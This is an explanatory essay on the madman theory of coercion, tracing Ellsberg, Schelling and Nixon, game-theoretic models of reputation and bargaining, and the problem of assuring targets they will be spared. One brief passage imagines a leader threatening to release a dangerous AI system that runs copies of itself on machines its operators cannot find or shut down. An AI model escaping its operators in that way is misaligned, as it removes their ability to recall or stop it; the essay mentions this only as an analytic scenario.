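# The madman theory: reputations for accepting catastrophe, and what they would mean for dangerous AI

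## The problem of threatening a shared disaster

The madman theory holds that a leader can win concessions from other countries by seeming irrational enough to carry out a threat that would ruin everyone, including the leader. The name comes from Richard Nixon, according to his chief of staff, and most discussion of the theory concerns nuclear weapons. But the reasoning is older than Nixon's presidency and applies to any threat that would hurt the person making it about as badly as the person being threatened.

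Threats to cause a shared disaster are hard to make believable. Suppose one government demands a piece of territory and says it will start a nuclear war if it doesn't get it. If the other government refuses, the first must either back down and be embarrassed or start a war that would destroy its own cities. Almost anyone would back down. The other government can work this out in advance, so it has little reason to give in. Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described this situation as a simple game in a March 1959 lecture. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the version RAND reprinted, gives the victim two choices, to resist or comply, and the threatener two, to accept or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too and may be plainly irrational, so most threats have a "built-in implausibility".

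Nuclear weapons made this a practical problem for governments. The United States had promised to fight for countries an ocean away, against an opponent that could devastate it in return. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire its missiles if the Soviet Union attacked France. American officials went to great lengths to insist that it would. Schelling observed that saying so did not make it true, and that people might not believe it even if it was. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had sat up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a different kind of decision, because a government might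 calculate that it was better not to.

### The parts of a threat

Coercion is the use of threats to influence someone else's choice. A robber who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim, but a pickpocket doesn't. Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force in much this way in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book. A bulldozer can push through a junction whatever the other drivers want, but the driver of an ordinary car has to threaten a collision and hope that the other driver values his car and his limbs. Coercion therefore needs a victim who has something to lose and can avoid losing it by giving way, and it works best when the threat doesn't have to be carried out. The two sides' interests must also overlap somewhat, because a threatener who simply enjoyed the victim's pain would have no reason to withhold it in exchange for anything.

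Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from doing something, as when a state lays a minefield along its border and waits. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop something they are already doing. In June 1945, for example, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied policy, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The French depended on those supplies, and they withdrew.

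Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the opponent has to make the first move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can always comply tomorrow. It also has to specify how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. Often the threatener must start doing the harmful thing and continue until the target gives way, so the threatener has to be able to bear the harm in the meantime. Truman's cut in supplies met that condition, but a nuclear strike doesn't. Schelling compared such a threat to that of someone who holds a large bomb and says he will throw it unless somebody moves. Nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage has happened. Schelling also liked a scene in the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife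 to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, the mate laughs because a man with a cut throat can't tell anyone anything, and the captain has to try something else.

A threat's credibility is the probability, as the target judges it, that the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses. Schelling's doubtful Frenchmen thought that the Soviets did not, or should not, find the American promise to strike Russia on France's behalf very credible. If the threatened war is terrible enough and the demand is small enough, even a modest chance of war may persuade a government to give way, so a leader who seems mad may succeed without making the threat seem almost certain to be carried out.

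People tend to forget that a threat also needs assurance, the promise, often unspoken, that the threatener will spare a target that complies. Schelling's example was "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also understands that he won't be shot if he stops. In his earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) had already applied the point to nuclear strategy, arguing that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise of nondestruction.

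Brinkmanship is the practice of raising a shared risk of disaster, one that neither side fully controls, until one side gives way. Two navies practice it when they keep sailing closer together in a disputed strait, because a nervous captain could start a battle that neither government ordered. The risk can make an opponent give way even when neither side would choose the disaster.

A leader who follows the madman strategy deliberately seems irrational, or indifferent to disaster, so that others will believe an extreme threat. If the strategy succeeds, the leader gains a reputation for madness, meaning that others believe, rightly or wrongly, that the leader departs from normal aims or reasoning in ways that make force more likely. In her 2019 study *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus pointed out that foreign governments react to what they think is true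 of a leader, so a sane leader with a convincing act should get the same response as one who really is unbalanced.

### The idea before Nixon

Niccolò Machiavelli is at most a distant ancestor of the madman theory. Histories of the theory often start with him because a chapter heading in his *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* calls it a very wise thing, at times, to simulate madness. The chapter tells the story of Junius Brutus, who played the fool under the kings of Rome. The historian Livy had explained this as a way for Brutus to live safely and keep his inheritance. Machiavelli thought Brutus also wanted to attract less notice while he waited for a chance to overthrow the kings. He then advised people too weak to make open war on a prince to befriend him, share his pleasures, and praise and do things contrary to what they think. Another translation, Standard Ebooks'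 *That on occasion it is wise to feign folly*, uses "folly" instead of "madness", and folly fits the story better because Brutus wanted the kings to overlook him. A leader who follows the madman strategy wants his opponents to be afraid of him.

The modern version begins with Ellsberg, who gave a series of public lectures for the Lowell Institute in Boston in March 1959. *Decision Theory*, a list of papers on his website, gives the series title as *The Art of Coercion: A Study of Threats in Economic Conflict and War*. The opening lecture offered four ways to overcome the inherent implausibility of such a threat. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last was Hitler, who he thought really was irrational.

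"The Political Uses of Madness", a later lecture in the series, took up the fourth method. McManus calls the lecture the first and most complete statement of the madman theory. In it, Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who threatens another state with war unless it meets his demand. He argued that when war would be very damaging, the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad", either because he is unpredictable or because he wants unusual things.

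Ellsberg did not mean this as advice to his own government. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that he had never thought the approach would appeal to an American leader, "nor be remotely advisable under any circumstances". He also told McManus by email that he had meant to warn about how adversaries of the United States might behave. He made both statements more than half a century after the lecture, and he had good reason to distance himself from Nixon, but what survives from the time mostly supports him. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War* (2026) describes the lecture as a study of Hitler's strategic use of perceived irrationality. When the Harvard student newspaper reported another of the lectures as a commentary on the Berlin crisis, Ellsberg objected in *To the Editors of the CRIMSON* that all six were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining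 and that he had drawn no lesson for Berlin from Hitler's success at Munich.

Ellsberg treated blackmail and deterrence as two names for the same art, and his analysis was general enough for anyone to use, including American presidents. He did not believe that Nixon had taken the idea from him.

In 1960 Schelling joked that no expurgated handbook of blackmail had yet appeared as a guide for parents, and added in a footnote that progress was being made, naming two of Ellsberg's lectures. He was interested in why being less than rational can help a person. It can make him hard to threaten, and it can make him good at threatening others, two advantages that are easy to confuse. Schelling noted that people have little reason to threaten someone who can't hear the threat or can't control himself. He later gave the example of Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, who received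 diplomats in his pajamas and reportedly wept. The British and Americans who warned him of ruin were unsure that he had understood. To illustrate the second advantage, Schelling used a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a small chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives. The chemist keeps his hand on a detonator in his pocket, and he explains that the London police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. The madman theory draws mainly on this second advantage.

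Schelling did not think that the United States should copy the chemist. He cited a 1959 meeting as evidence for the opposite view. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance as shrewd deterrence. Schelling granted that it might intimidate somebody, but he wanted "something a little less idiosyncratic for 50 billion dollars a year" of defense spending. He also doubted that a government with a duty to look responsible could keep seeming impetuous about its gravest decisions. He thought Americans lacked the character of fanatics, could not frighten countries as Hitler had, and would "have to substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity".

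He used "skill" to mean arranging matters so that the threatener cannot easily back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it will fight because it cannot retreat, and the enemy can see this without judging whether the general is sane. Chiang Kai-shek did much the same when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. He could hardly have evacuated them under fire, so any attack would have meant a battle and probably American involvement. This method works without a reputation for madness, as long as the threatener can give up his options where the enemy can see it.

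Schelling thought a threat of shared disaster could still be somewhat credible. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" on the Soviet Union. The threat looked inconsistent with the policy of controlled and flexible response that his defense secretary had set out less than six months earlier, but Schelling found it "not entirely incredible". He wrote that a responsible government has trouble seeming irrational whenever that would be useful, but has just as much trouble guaranteeing that it will stay moderate. There is therefore some fear that it will lose control even when it isn't pretending to be irrational.

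Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist of the period, had fewer qualms. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) he remarked that looking a little crazy might be an effective way to make an adversary back down.

### Nixon's phrase, and a newer kind of threat

The name came later, in *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of Nixon's White House chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. In an often-quoted passage, which McManus also quotes, Nixon tells Haldeman, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." He wants the North Vietnamese to think he has "reached the point that I might do anything to stop the war". His people will let slip that he is obsessed with communism, that nobody can hold him back when he is angry, and that he has "his hand on the nuclear button". He predicts that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, will then be in Paris within two days, "begging for peace".

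The quotation comes from Haldeman's memoir, which appeared nine years after Nixon took office, so it is better evidence of the idea than of the exact words. Nixon's conduct, including a secret nuclear alert in October 1969, has to be judged separately. But the passage does show that he had compellence in mind. He wanted North Vietnam to stop fighting and come to terms, and he expected a rumor about his temper to achieve this in two days.

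Scholars and commentators still dispute whether a reputation for madness wins concessions. After Donald Trump became president in 2017, the columnist Charles Krauthammer suggested that such a reputation could help American foreign policy. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied, in effect, that it is hard to name a leader who benefited from one. Their disagreement is partly about facts, and that part can now be checked against cases, statistics and experiments.

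The threatened disaster could also be dangerous AI, meaning an AI system that its own operators have reason to think they could not reliably direct or stop. A leader could threaten to empower such a system by giving it authority, access or resources with which it could do large-scale harm, such as control of a country's cyberweapons. An empowered system is released once it acts in the world beyond its operators' power to recall it, for instance by running copies of itself on machines that they can't find or shut down. The leader's own country would be exposed along with everyone else's, so the threat is hard to believe for the same reason as a threat of nuclear war. A leader might be tempted to make it believable in the same way, by seeming willing to accept catastrophe.

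## How apparent madness can make a threat believable

A government facing a threat has to compare a certain loss with a possible one. Let L be the loss from conceding, D the loss from the threatened disaster, and p the threat's credibility, meaning how likely the government thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. If the government refuses, it loses nothing if the threatener backs down and D if he doesn't, which averages to p × D. It therefore does better to concede when p × D is larger than L, or equivalently when p is larger than L/D.

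Suppose the disputed territory is worth 10 units to the target. If the target would lose 50 units in a war, it should give way only if it puts the chance of war above 20%. If it would lose 1,000, any chance above 1% is enough. The worse the threatened war, the less the target has to suspect that the threatener is mad for the threat to work. Ellsberg said in his lecture on madness, as McManus quotes him, that the blackmailer's opponents should believe that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". Even a 1% chance, which people usually ignore, would make conceding as good as resisting for the target facing the larger war, and better if the war were slightly worse.

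A sane leader can't exploit this just by threatening something worse. A worse war would also hurt his own country more, so the target becomes surer that he is bluffing, and p falls along with L/D. The madman theory requires a leader whose p doesn't fall as the disaster grows, because he either doesn't think about the harm or doesn't mind it.

The same inequality limits what the leader can ask for. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, compares extortion to haggling over the gains from a trade, since both sides prefer some payment to the worst outcome. The target should pay at most p × D. If the disaster would cost 1,000, a 1% suspicion supports a demand of up to 10, and a 5% suspicion supports up to 50. Even a very frightening leader should expect a refusal if he asks for more than his reputation supports.

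This arithmetic is incomplete because a government that gives in to one threat may invite others, so L has to include that loss as well as the territory. It also assumes that conceding ends the danger, which the target of a mad leader has special reason to doubt. And no intelligence service can tell a 0.5% chance of war from a 2% chance, although with D at 1,000 that difference decides whether the target should give in. A government might treat both chances as zero, or be so frightened of war that it ignores the odds. A slight suspicion of madness can be enough to make a careful target concede, but whether real governments respond to such suspicions has to be tested with statistics and experiments.

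### Unpredictable leaders and leaders with unusual aims

Ellsberg's two forms of apparent madness, unpredictability and what he called "deviation from 'normal' payoffs", raise p in different ways.

If the target refuses, the threatener can compare the harm he would suffer by carrying out the punishment with what he would gain from it. For most leaders and most disasters the harm is far larger, so they won't punish and p is close to zero. An unpredictable leader may not make the comparison. A few leaders might act at random, but McManus thinks it is more common for a leader to decide emotionally and order an attack in anger. Even if he is sensible most of the time, an occasional lapse is enough to worry the target.

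A leader with extreme preferences does weigh gains against losses, but he values them very differently from most leaders. Ellsberg's examples were a blackmailer who is entirely indifferent to the losses a war would bring and one who will accept nothing less than total victory. McManus adds an unusually high tolerance for risk. Game theorists would call such a leader rational because he chooses the best means to his ends, but most other people would call him mad if he thought a war that killed hundreds of thousands was a minor loss.

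Unpredictability usually gives a small p, while extreme preferences can push it close to 100%. Suppose the target thinks a leader has a bad temper and would start a war after about 5% of refusals. With L at 10, that risk is enough to make the target give in if it would lose 1,000 in the war (an expected loss of 50), but not if it would lose 50 (an expected loss of 2.5). A leader who seems not to mind war at all would get his way in both cases. Ellsberg therefore thought unpredictability most useful against a target that will tolerate only a very small risk. McManus also concludes that some opponents who would back down if war were certain will risk it if it is uncertain.

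Ellsberg thought that Hitler had benefited from seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and from seeming to have abnormal preferences when he demanded the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. British officials at the time used the word "mad" more loosely. On 3 September 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad", but after meeting Hitler he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus concludes from such records that the British expected Hitler to weigh his options, but according to extreme preferences. The difference matters to a government deciding how to respond, because an angry leader may calm down if the government plays for time, but a leader who sees little harm in war probably won't change his mind that quickly.

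### How a sane leader can pass for a mad one

Foreign governments have to infer a leader's preferences and self-control from what he does, such as shouting at ambassadors or putting bombers on alert. They have to judge how much more often a mad leader would do these things than a sane one, and then use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their belief that he is mad.

An alarming act is evidence that a leader is mad only if mad leaders are more likely than sane ones to perform it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 leaders are mad, so the target initially gives each a 5% chance of being mad. If 80% of mad leaders and 20% of sane ones would perform the act, then 40 mad leaders and 190 sane ones perform it, and the chance that a leader who performs it is mad is 40 in 230, or about 17%. If 80% of sane leaders would perform it too, then 40 mad leaders and 760 sane ones do, and the chance stays at 5%.

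Even the successful performance has a limited effect on the target's decision. If we assume for simplicity that a mad leader would certainly carry out the threat and a sane one never would, p equals the belief that the leader is mad. With L at 10, raising that belief from 5% to 17% changes the target's decision only if its loss from the disaster would be between about 58 and 200. If the loss would be smaller, the target still refuses at 17%, and if it would be larger, the target would already have conceded at 5%. If the target's initial belief were only 0.1%, the same act would raise it to about 0.4%, and the target wouldn't concede even to avoid a loss of 1,000.

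A second outburst is much weaker evidence of madness than the first, because a sane leader who has decided to fake one will fake another. If the second were independent of the first and had the same odds, it would raise the target's belief that the leader is mad to about 46%, but the actual rise would be smaller. An act that sane leaders avoid would be more convincing. If only 1% of them would do it, compared with 80% of mad leaders, a single instance would raise the belief from 5% to about 81%. Sane leaders mostly avoid expensive or dangerous acts, so an impostor who wants to be convincing has to do something of that kind.

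Treating the 20% as fixed is also a problem. If acting mad wins concessions, more sane leaders will want to do it, and as they do, the act becomes less convincing and wins fewer concessions. Game theorists have built several models to work out where this process stops.

### Models with a small chance of a mad opponent

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in, say, twenty towns, where a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. If a competitor opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The only reason to fight would be to scare off later competitors. In the last town there are none left to scare, so the chain will share. The competitor in the nineteenth town can work out that a fight there wouldn't affect the last town, so it expects the chain to share there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier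 town, so all twenty competitors open.

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) added a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs. Suppose there is a slight chance that the chain prefers price wars to sharing a market. A chain that shares a market then reveals that it is an ordinary one, so even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on. For example, suppose each competitor would gain as much from sharing a market as it would lose in a price war. The competitor in the last town stays out only if it thinks the chain is more than 50% likely to prefer price wars. In the town before, a suspicion of 25% is enough, because an ordinary chain may also fight there to protect its reputation. The required suspicion halves with each additional town to come. If the competitors start with a suspicion of 1%, the first fourteen stay away without the chain having to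 fight a single price war.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to gain from a little suspicion, but it applies only partly to threats of catastrophe. The chain has many later competitors to deter, and it can survive a price war if one of them tests it. A leader can't fight a nuclear war to deter the next opponent. He has to build his reputation through lesser acts, such as a tantrum or an alert, and his opponent has to decide how much they reveal about what he would do with his missiles.

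The chain's competitors also have no reputation of their own. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul gave both sides one in a bargaining model they published in 2000. Two people have to divide a sum of money, and each has a small chance of being an obstinate type who demands a fixed share and never takes less. A sane bargainer who reveals that he is sane has to accept the other's terms, so two sane bargainers both act obstinate and wait for the other to give in. Waiting costs them both money. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, summarize the result as inefficient delay caused by a slight possibility of irrationality on either side. Two governments that both tried the madman strategy could expect a similar delay, but in the middle of a crisis.

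Acharya and Grillo model war partly to find out when the madman strategy works. In the simplest version, country A chooses between peace and attack. If A attacks, country B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or start a total war. A sane A prefers the armistice, so its threat of total war is empty. If both countries know that they are both sane, A keeps the peace. Acharya and Grillo then let B suspect that A is a "crazy type" that always attacks and always chooses total war.

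In the worked example, B thinks there is just a 1% chance that A is crazy. A is militarily stronger, so an armistice is only slightly better for B than surrender. B values an armistice at 1.1, surrender at 1 and total war at 0. Compared with an armistice, B loses 0.1 by surrendering and 1.1 in a total war, so L/D is about 9%. B should therefore surrender if it thinks A is more than 9% likely to be crazy.

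If a sane A always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack. Its suspicion that A is crazy would stay at 1%, and it would retaliate. If only crazy leaders attacked, B would surrender to any attack at once, and a sane A could easily take advantage by attacking. In the only stable solution, a sane A attacks about 10% of the time, which is just rare enough for an attack to raise B's suspicion from 1% to 9%. At that level B is indifferent between retaliating and surrendering, and it retaliates about 91% of the time.

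The chance of war is about 10%, ten times the initial chance that A was crazy. More than 90% of these wars are between two sane governments and end in an armistice. Total war happens only when A is crazy and B retaliates, which occurs in about 0.9% of disputes. A sane A gains nothing on average. It ends up 1 better off than peace each time B surrenders and 0.1 worse off each time there is an armistice, but B retaliates so often that the gains and losses cancel out. B is worse off than if nobody had ever suspected A of being crazy.

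In the full model either country may be crazy, and B can offer A concessions after an attack. A sane A can then gain by pretending to be crazy. If A's reputation for madness is already strong enough and B is very probably sane, a sane A attacks every time, and B concedes often enough to make this worthwhile. If each side has only a slight suspicion that the other is crazy, A again gains nothing over peace by pretending. If B is likely enough to be crazy, a sane A does not attack. Acharya and Grillo's country thus needs to be under substantial suspicion of madness to gain from pretending, whereas a very small suspicion is enough to benefit Kreps and Wilson's chain.

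The main reason is that B sometimes holds out, even at the risk of fighting, because always giving in would attract every sane leader willing to imitate a mad one. Acharya and Grillo call this the defense motive. They also find that if the crazy type asks for more, B never becomes more willing to give in and may become less so. If the demand is large enough, B would rather fight to an armistice than meet it, so sane leaders have no reason to imitate the crazy type. A leader who wants to seem mad should therefore avoid being linked with demands that nobody would grant.

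Both of these models take the mad leader as given and examine who would imitate him. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) examines how real toughness could arise. In its model, actors bargain over resources, and those who end up with more resources have more successors with the same preferences. Some actors are "irrationally" tough, in that they turn down low offers even when fighting would leave them with less. They get better bargains because others know they have to offer more, but they also get into more wasteful conflicts. Little and Zeitzoff find that evolution produces such biases, which inevitably lead to some fighting. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, reach a similar conclusion for small groups of players, such as neighboring countries. In their model, the preferences that survive lead players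 to reject peaceful divisions more often and fight instead.

Acharya and Grillo agree with Little and Zeitzoff that seeming or being unreasonable can improve the terms a leader gets, but also makes war more likely. McManus counts their models as support for the madman theory but doubts how far they apply, since each uses a narrow definition of madness and a particular bargaining procedure. Acharya and Grillo's crazy leader, for example, stops fighting once B concedes enough, so B never has to worry about conceding and being attacked anyway. Their example also depends on limited war being possible. A sane A is willing to attack 10% of the time because an armistice leaves it only slightly worse off. If every retaliation led straight to nuclear war, a sane leader would have far more reason not to pretend to be crazy.

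### Throwing away the steering wheel

Schelling's alternative to madness was for the threatener to give up his ability to retreat, in view of the enemy. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves is humiliated. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives sample payoffs. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, he gets −2 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. With these numbers, a driver should swerve if he thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of going straight. If a driver tears out his steering wheel and throws it out the window in full view, the other driver knows he will go straight and should therefore swerve.

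In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described a skillful driver in a game of chicken who combines the madman strategy with throwing out the steering wheel. He gets into the car drunk and puts on very dark glasses before he throws out the wheel. The drink and the glasses are meant to make his opponent doubt his judgment. Throwing out the wheel would work just as well if he were sober, because he could no longer swerve.

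Self-binding and apparent madness have nearly opposite effects on predictability. In a game of chicken, if one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other knows what will happen whether he swerves or goes straight. If the first driver is drunk instead, the other can't be sure what will happen in either case. Extreme preferences are closer to self-binding, because a leader who is known to care only about victory is easy to predict. But the target has to infer those preferences from the leader's behavior, which is difficult because he may be faking them, whereas the other driver can see that the wheel is gone.

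Self-binding therefore seems the better method, but a leader might still prefer to appear mad for two reasons. First, he may be unable to bind himself. A president who can order a nuclear strike can usually also decide against it, and it's hard for him to prove to foreigners that he no longer has that choice. Second, self-binding is very dangerous when it fails. If a driver throws out his steering wheel and the other driver isn't looking, or has just thrown out his own, they crash. A sane leader who only pretends to be mad can still back down at the last moment. But his opponent knows this, and the more the opponent suspects that he is pretending, the lower p is.

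Targets can bind themselves as well. The Alignment Forum post treats blackmail as a version of chicken in which a victim who gives in gets −2, and both sides get −10 if he refuses. If the victim has already made it impossible for himself to give in, a sane blackmailer has no reason to threaten him. If the blackmailer really is mad, the same precaution could guarantee disaster, so a blackmailer who seems mad may discourage targets from taking it.

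Sandeep Baliga, an economist at Northwestern University who applies game theory to international relations, thinks leaders should usually be predictable. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), he grants that randomness can help in poker, where one player's loss is another's gain. But war destroys things that both sides could have kept, so a leader should aim to influence the opponent's choices, and the opponent must therefore know what each choice will bring. He compares an unpredictable leader to an employer who pays at random, which would leave staff with no reason to work. Baliga argues that a madman is useful only if he does something crazy when others refuse him and is accommodating when they comply, and that a leader who can manage this is "no longer mad".

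## Why the target must also believe it will be spared

A leader who means to spare those who comply still has to make them believe it beforehand. The gunman in Schelling's example cannot deter someone who expects to be shot whether he stops or takes one more step. Schelling had run into the same problem at home, where he sometimes kept order by vaguely threatening to get angry. When the threat was having some effect on one child, another would point out that "Daddy's mad already," which implied that behaving would not prevent his anger.

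A leader who seems permanently enraged is in the same position. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the general problem the assurance dilemma: whatever a government does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. He thinks this helps to explain why American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on the count, although few countries could do more damage. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), mention another possible explanation, that the United States can carry out threats so easily that making them reveals little about its resolve. But they agree with Pauly that a target considers both how likely the threatener is to punish it for resisting and how likely he is to leave it alone if it complies.

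### The calculation with both risks

The rule that a target should concede when p is larger than L/D covers only the risk of resisting. Let q be the risk that the disaster happens even if the target concedes. The target's expected loss is then p × D if it refuses and L + q × D if it concedes, because it gives up the territory and may suffer the disaster anyway. It does better to concede only if (p − q) × D is larger than L, which means that conceding must reduce the risk of disaster by more than L/D.

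A stronger reputation for madness can be worth less than a mild one. Suppose L is 10 and D is 100, so the target concedes only if doing so lowers the risk of war by more than 10 percentage points. Facing a leader with a mild reputation, the target puts the risk at 15% if it refuses and 2% if it concedes. Its expected loss is 15 if it refuses and 12 if it concedes, so it concedes. Facing a leader with a strong reputation, it puts the risks at 40% and 35%. Its expected loss is now 40 if it refuses and 45 if it concedes, so it refuses, even though it is much more afraid of this leader.

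If the disaster were worse, a smaller difference between the two risks would be enough to make conceding worthwhile. With D at 1,000, the five points between 40% and 35% are worth 50 to the target, and it should concede to both leaders. Pauly also argues that assurances need not be perfectly credible, since targets accept a higher risk of being punished anyway to avoid a more severe punishment. So a leader who threatens nuclear war might need only a very weak assurance, but he would still need one, because if p and q are equal the target gains nothing by conceding, however terrible the war. It's also doubtful that any government could estimate the two risks precisely enough to be sure that a five-point gap existed.

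The target may also be able to attack first. Suppose it could start a war that removes the leader, and would lose 30 by doing so. Against the leader with the mild reputation, it would do better to concede, which loses it only 12. Against the leader with the strong reputation, attacking loses it the least of its three options. Schelling warned, in writing about surprise attack, that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly. A first strike on a well-armed nuclear power would rarely leave the attacker with small losses, so the danger is greatest for a feared leader who is still weak.

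Assurance is also harder in compellence than in deterrence. A government that wants to deter an enemy shows that it keeps its promise every day that the enemy stays back and nobody shoots. A government that tells the enemy to move back a mile has to promise not to demand a second mile, and Schelling thought that only a long record of keeping its word could make that promise believable in advance. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk by McManus, applies this problem to the madman theory. She argues that perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit to peace, especially when the reputation is very strong.

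### Kydd and McManus's model

In 2017, McManus and another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, published a formal model of threats and assurances in which a state can attack even after the target has met its demand. According to McManus's summary, a state that would suffer less from war can find it harder to get its way peacefully, because the target fears another conflict later and hesitates to make concessions that would weaken it.

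An example with invented numbers, not Kydd and McManus's, shows how this can happen. Two countries share land worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A leader who holds land worth 15 demands another 40, including the hills along the border. He would win a war 50% of the time now and 80% of the time with the hills. War is therefore worth 50 to him now and 80 once he has the hills, minus his losses from the fighting.

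A cautious leader who would lose 30 by fighting values war at 20 now, more than the 15 he holds, so his threat is credible. Once his neighbor has conceded, he holds 55 and war is worth 50, so he keeps the peace. A reckless leader who would lose only 5 values war at 45 now, so his threat is even more credible. But after the concession he holds 55 and war is worth 75, so he will attack unless he gets at least 20 more.

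Suppose a war would do 20 worth of damage to the neighbor. If it fights at once, it expects 50 − 20 = 30. If it concedes to the cautious leader, it keeps 45. If it concedes to the reckless one, it must either hand over another 20, leaving it with 25, or fight from a worse position and expect 0. It should therefore give in to the cautious leader and fight the reckless one, although the reckless one's threat is easier to believe. The neighbor might still appease the reckless leader with other land that didn't make him stronger, if he would accept it.

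Cebul and colleagues, who discuss the same model, report that a public promise can help because a leader who would suffer politically at home for breaking it can settle for less. In the example, if breaking his promise would reduce the reckless leader's payoff by 25, attacking would be worth only 50 to him and he would be content with 55. They think this is at best an indirect way for a promise to become credible, and they cite doubts about whether leaders do suffer at home for breaking promises. A public promise seems particularly unlikely to help a madman, because a government that thinks he doesn't mind hundreds of thousands of deaths will hardly expect him to mind being embarrassed in front of his own public.

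They have more confidence in a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by leaving targets alone after they comply. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and spent years persuading other governments that Germany was satisfied. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to consider an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. When it gave China a history of restraint, they found its assurances more credible. The respondents were members of the public and the scenario did not present China as mad, so the results support the general point about assurance, not the madman theory specifically.

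Cebul and colleagues also argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats. That is plausible for a government with steady aims, which can punish every refusal and reward every concession. A leader known for outbursts would have to persuade others that he can't control himself when they refuse him but can when they comply.

### Four kinds of apparent madness

McManus thinks some leaders can manage this, depending on the kind of madness others see in them. She keeps Ellsberg's distinction between leaders with extreme preferences and leaders who depart from reasoning about consequences. She then distinguishes madness that opponents expect only over a particular issue or in particular circumstances (situational) from madness they expect all the time (dispositional). She classifies leaders by how opponents expect them to behave rather than by diagnosis, since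 psychologists often disagree even about patients they have met. The table gives her prediction for each type and the case she used to examine it.

| | Situational | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme preferences** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) |
| **Departure from reasoning about consequences** | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Qaddafi) |

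A leader who would accept any loss for one province, but has ordinary preferences about everything else, comes closest to fitting the madman strategy. His opponent is nearly certain of war if it refuses his demand (high p) and has little reason to expect war if it gives in (low q). It also has little reason to fear that giving in will set a precedent, since the leader doesn't feel as strongly about anything else.

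If a leader has extreme preferences about everything, his threat is just as credible as if they concerned only one issue, but the opponent can expect more demands after this one. It will have to keep conceding or eventually fight, and it may prefer to fight before he grows stronger. McManus allows that the opponent might still comply to gain time.

A leader who is sensible until provoked can also benefit, because an opponent can avoid his temper by complying. He benefits less than the man obsessed with a province, since his opponent can hope he will calm down. A leader subject to moods or delusions might attack whatever an opponent does, so complying makes the opponent very little safer, and p and q are close together.

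McManus assumes for simplicity that opponents know which type they are facing. In practice they have to guess, and a leader who wants everything has a reason to claim he wants only one thing.

### Hitler and Khrushchev

In 1938 the British government had to make this guess about Hitler. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, said in August that Hitler was for all practical purposes a madman. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, wrote that his "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless". Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war.

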